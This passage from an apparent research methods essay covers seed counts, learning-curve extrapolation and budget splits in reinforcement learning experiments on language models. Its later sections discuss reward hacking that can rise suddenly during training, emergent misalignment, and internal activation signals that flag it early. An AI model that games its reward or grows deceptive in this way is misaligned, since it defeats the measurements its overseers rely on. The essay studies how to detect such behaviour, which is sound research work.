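At 180 steps, the exact-match reward came last with all three seeds. If the rewards were equivalent, a particular one would come last every time with probability $(1/3)^3 = 1/27 \approx 0.037$. This figure applies only if the reward was chosen in advance. Jayadas and colleagues had set out to test the exact-match reward but hadn't recorded a prediction that it would lose, so they also report 2/27 for it coming either first every time or last every time, and 3/27 for any one of the three rewards coming last every time. Only 1/27 is below 0.05.

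With the longer limits, the exact-match reward came last with two seeds out of three. If the rankings were random, the chance of it coming last at least twice would be $7/27 \approx 0.26$. Jayadas and colleagues emphasise the 180-step result because all nine runs reached that point, which makes averages across seeds comparable. Rankings within a seed don't need a common limit across seeds, since the three rewards have the same limit for each seed. The change with seed 44 therefore suggests that the model may simply learn more slowly with the exact-match reward.

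The size of the gap is also uncertain. At 180 steps, partial credit alone beat exact match by 1.2, 1.9 and 6.9 points, and a paired t-test on these differences gives a p-value of about 0.2. Each score is the best of roughly 18 to 31 checkpoints, selected using the same questions used to calculate the score. Jayadas and colleagues think only the 6.9-point gap is clearly larger than the error this selection can cause, and that gap shrank to 3.4 points with longer training.

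The rewards differed more consistently in how often the models hit the length limit. At the end of training, the models with partial credit hit it in about 1% of attempts, while the exact-match models hit it in 9.7%, 14.1% and 35.6%. The exact-match rate was higher with every seed, but it varied so much that a single run would have given a poor estimate of it.

### Convergence by extrapolation

When a run is too expensive to continue until its score levels off, researchers can fit a curve to the early part and estimate where it will end. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use

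$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_C$ is the success rate after an amount of computing $C$, $R_0$ is the starting rate and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches. Half of the total gain has occurred at $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steep the rise is. With $B = 2$, a run has made 80% of its eventual gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 90% at three times. The estimated remaining gain, $A - R_C$, is a more informative measure of convergence than a flat stretch, and unlike the test of Jia and colleagues it doesn't require the rest of the run. It does require the formula to stay correct beyond the data.

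Khatri and colleagues measured success on 1,000 mathematics problems held out of training, with 16 answers to each. They excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from most fits because including them made the fits less stable. For several runs, they fitted the curve up to 8,000 GPU-hours and trained to 16,000, and the later scores stayed close to the prediction. In their largest run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted the score at 100,000.

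Khatri and colleagues trained their main recipe three times and found that the estimated ceiling varied by ±0.02. They use this margin to judge whether two recipes differ. A change in numerical precision raised another recipe's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, which easily exceeds the margin. Smaller differences are harder to judge, partly because they don't specify in the main text whether 0.02 is a standard deviation or half the range. If it is a standard deviation, three runs leave the true value anywhere between about 0.01 and 0.13. The margin also comes from a recipe designed to be stable, and less stable recipes could easily vary more.

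A good fit doesn't establish that a ceiling exists. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared this curve with one that has no ceiling,

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}}\log(C/C_{\text{ref}}),$$

in which $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of computing and every doubling of $C$ adds the same amount to the score. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued to step 350, or nearly twice the computing. Within the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. Afterwards, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Someone who stopped at step 200 couldn't have known which run was close to its limit. The predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning problems.

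### Behaviour that appears suddenly

A fitted curve predicts only the measure it was fitted to. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, the strict and loose rewards gave almost the same solve rate, so extrapolating that rate wouldn't have revealed that one model wrote twice as many slow programs for hard problems. The models from all six rewards still behaved alike after 400 steps, but their behavior clearly differed by step 3,600. Khatri and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when training with small batches, where success on the held-out problems kept rising after scores on other benchmarks had stopped improving.

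Researchers could instead fit the curve to the unsafe behaviour itself, but they would have little data to fit if that behaviour rises suddenly. Suppose the rate of reward hacking follows the same formula with $R_0 = 0$, $A = 1$ and a steep $B = 10$. At $C_{\text{mid}}$, half of the answers are hacks. At half that compute, the rate is $1/(1+2^{10})$, or about 0.1%, which is about 16 hacks in 16,000 answers. At a quarter, the rate is about one in a million, and 16,000 answers would almost certainly include no hacks.

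Even the 16 early hacks wouldn't show how far the rate will rise. Well below $C_{\text{mid}}$, the formula is approximately

$$R(C) \approx \frac{A}{C_{\text{mid}}^{B}}\,C^B,$$

so the data can determine $B$ and the fraction in front, but not $A$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ separately. A behaviour that levels off at 1% and one that takes over completely can look the same at this stage. If the behaviour depends on the model stumbling on an exploit by chance, the starting point will also differ between runs, and a curve fitted to one run can't predict when it will occur in another.

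Extrapolation is more useful when a behaviour grows gradually and researchers measure it often. The misalignment that Wang and colleagues observed increased as training continued, so it might have been suitable for extrapolation. They also found a pattern of activity inside the models, associated with toxic characters, that sometimes indicated misalignment before the models' sampled answers did. Tracking such a pattern could give earlier warning than a curve of successes, but researchers would still have to check in several runs how often it gives a false alarm or misses the behaviour.

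### Dividing a fixed budget

The amount of compute a run uses doesn't fully explain how often researchers repeat it. All the experiments in this table used reinforcement learning, but they ran on different graphics processors, so their GPU-hours are only roughly comparable.

| Experiment | Cost of one run | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos, Greek reasoning | 78 GPU-hours | 1 |
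| Jayadas and colleagues, search | $120 to $140 at full length | 3 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | About 610 GPU-hours | 3 for three of six rewards |
| Zheng and colleagues, 32 billion parameters, no tools | About 11,300 GPU-hours | 3 for three of six rewards |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 16,000 GPU-hours | 3 for the main recipe |

Training a smaller model is the cheapest way to get more runs. Zheng and colleagues' figures imply that one run of their larger model costs as much as 18 runs of the smaller one. (Their text gives 32 machines for the smaller model, but their cost table lists 32 processors. If the text is right, the saving is much less.) But the smaller model's solve rate varied about twice as much between seeds as the larger model's. Its trade-off between slow and incorrect programs also appeared on medium problems, while the larger model's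 appeared only on hard ones.

Even models of similar size can respond differently to the same training. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, the two models' scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. So although eighteen runs of a small model are a good way to discover that a method sometimes fails, they are a poor basis for estimating how often it fails in a large model.

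Repeating only the main condition, as Khatri and colleagues did, gives an estimate of the spread between runs but does little to make comparisons with other conditions more precise. If both conditions have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the difference between the mean of $n$ runs of one and a single run of the other is $\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$, which never falls below $\sigma$ however large $n$ is. In the table, $s$ is the standard deviation estimated from the runs.

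| Runs of main condition and comparison | Standard error of the difference | Half-width of the 95% t-interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | $1.41\sigma$ | Cannot be calculated |
| 3 and 1 | $1.15\sigma$ | $5.0s$ |
| 2 and 2 | $1.00\sigma$ | $4.3s$ |
| 5 and 1 | $1.10\sigma$ | $3.0s$ |
| 3 and 3 | $0.82\sigma$ | $2.3s$ |

With six runs and two conditions, it is better to train three of each than five of one and one of the other. A researcher who planned to try six variants once each would often learn more about safety by choosing the most important comparison and running each side three times. The exception is a set of variants with a natural order, such as the six rewards of Zheng and colleagues, where a trend across the variants can replace repeats.

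Shorter runs also save compute, for example by training two models to the halfway point instead of one to the end. This is reasonable for the score that Khatri and colleagues fitted, because they could predict the second half of a run from the first. But a safety experiment that stops halfway would miss any behaviour that appears later, and in the search experiment even the ranking of the rewards changed with more steps. At least one run of each condition should last as long as the training that the claim covers.

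If the budget allows only one run, researchers can limit the claim to the model they trained and report an interval over many prompts. One run can also show that a method sometimes produces deception or reward hacking, but it cannot show that the method usually does so, or that a variant which behaved well in its only run is safer.
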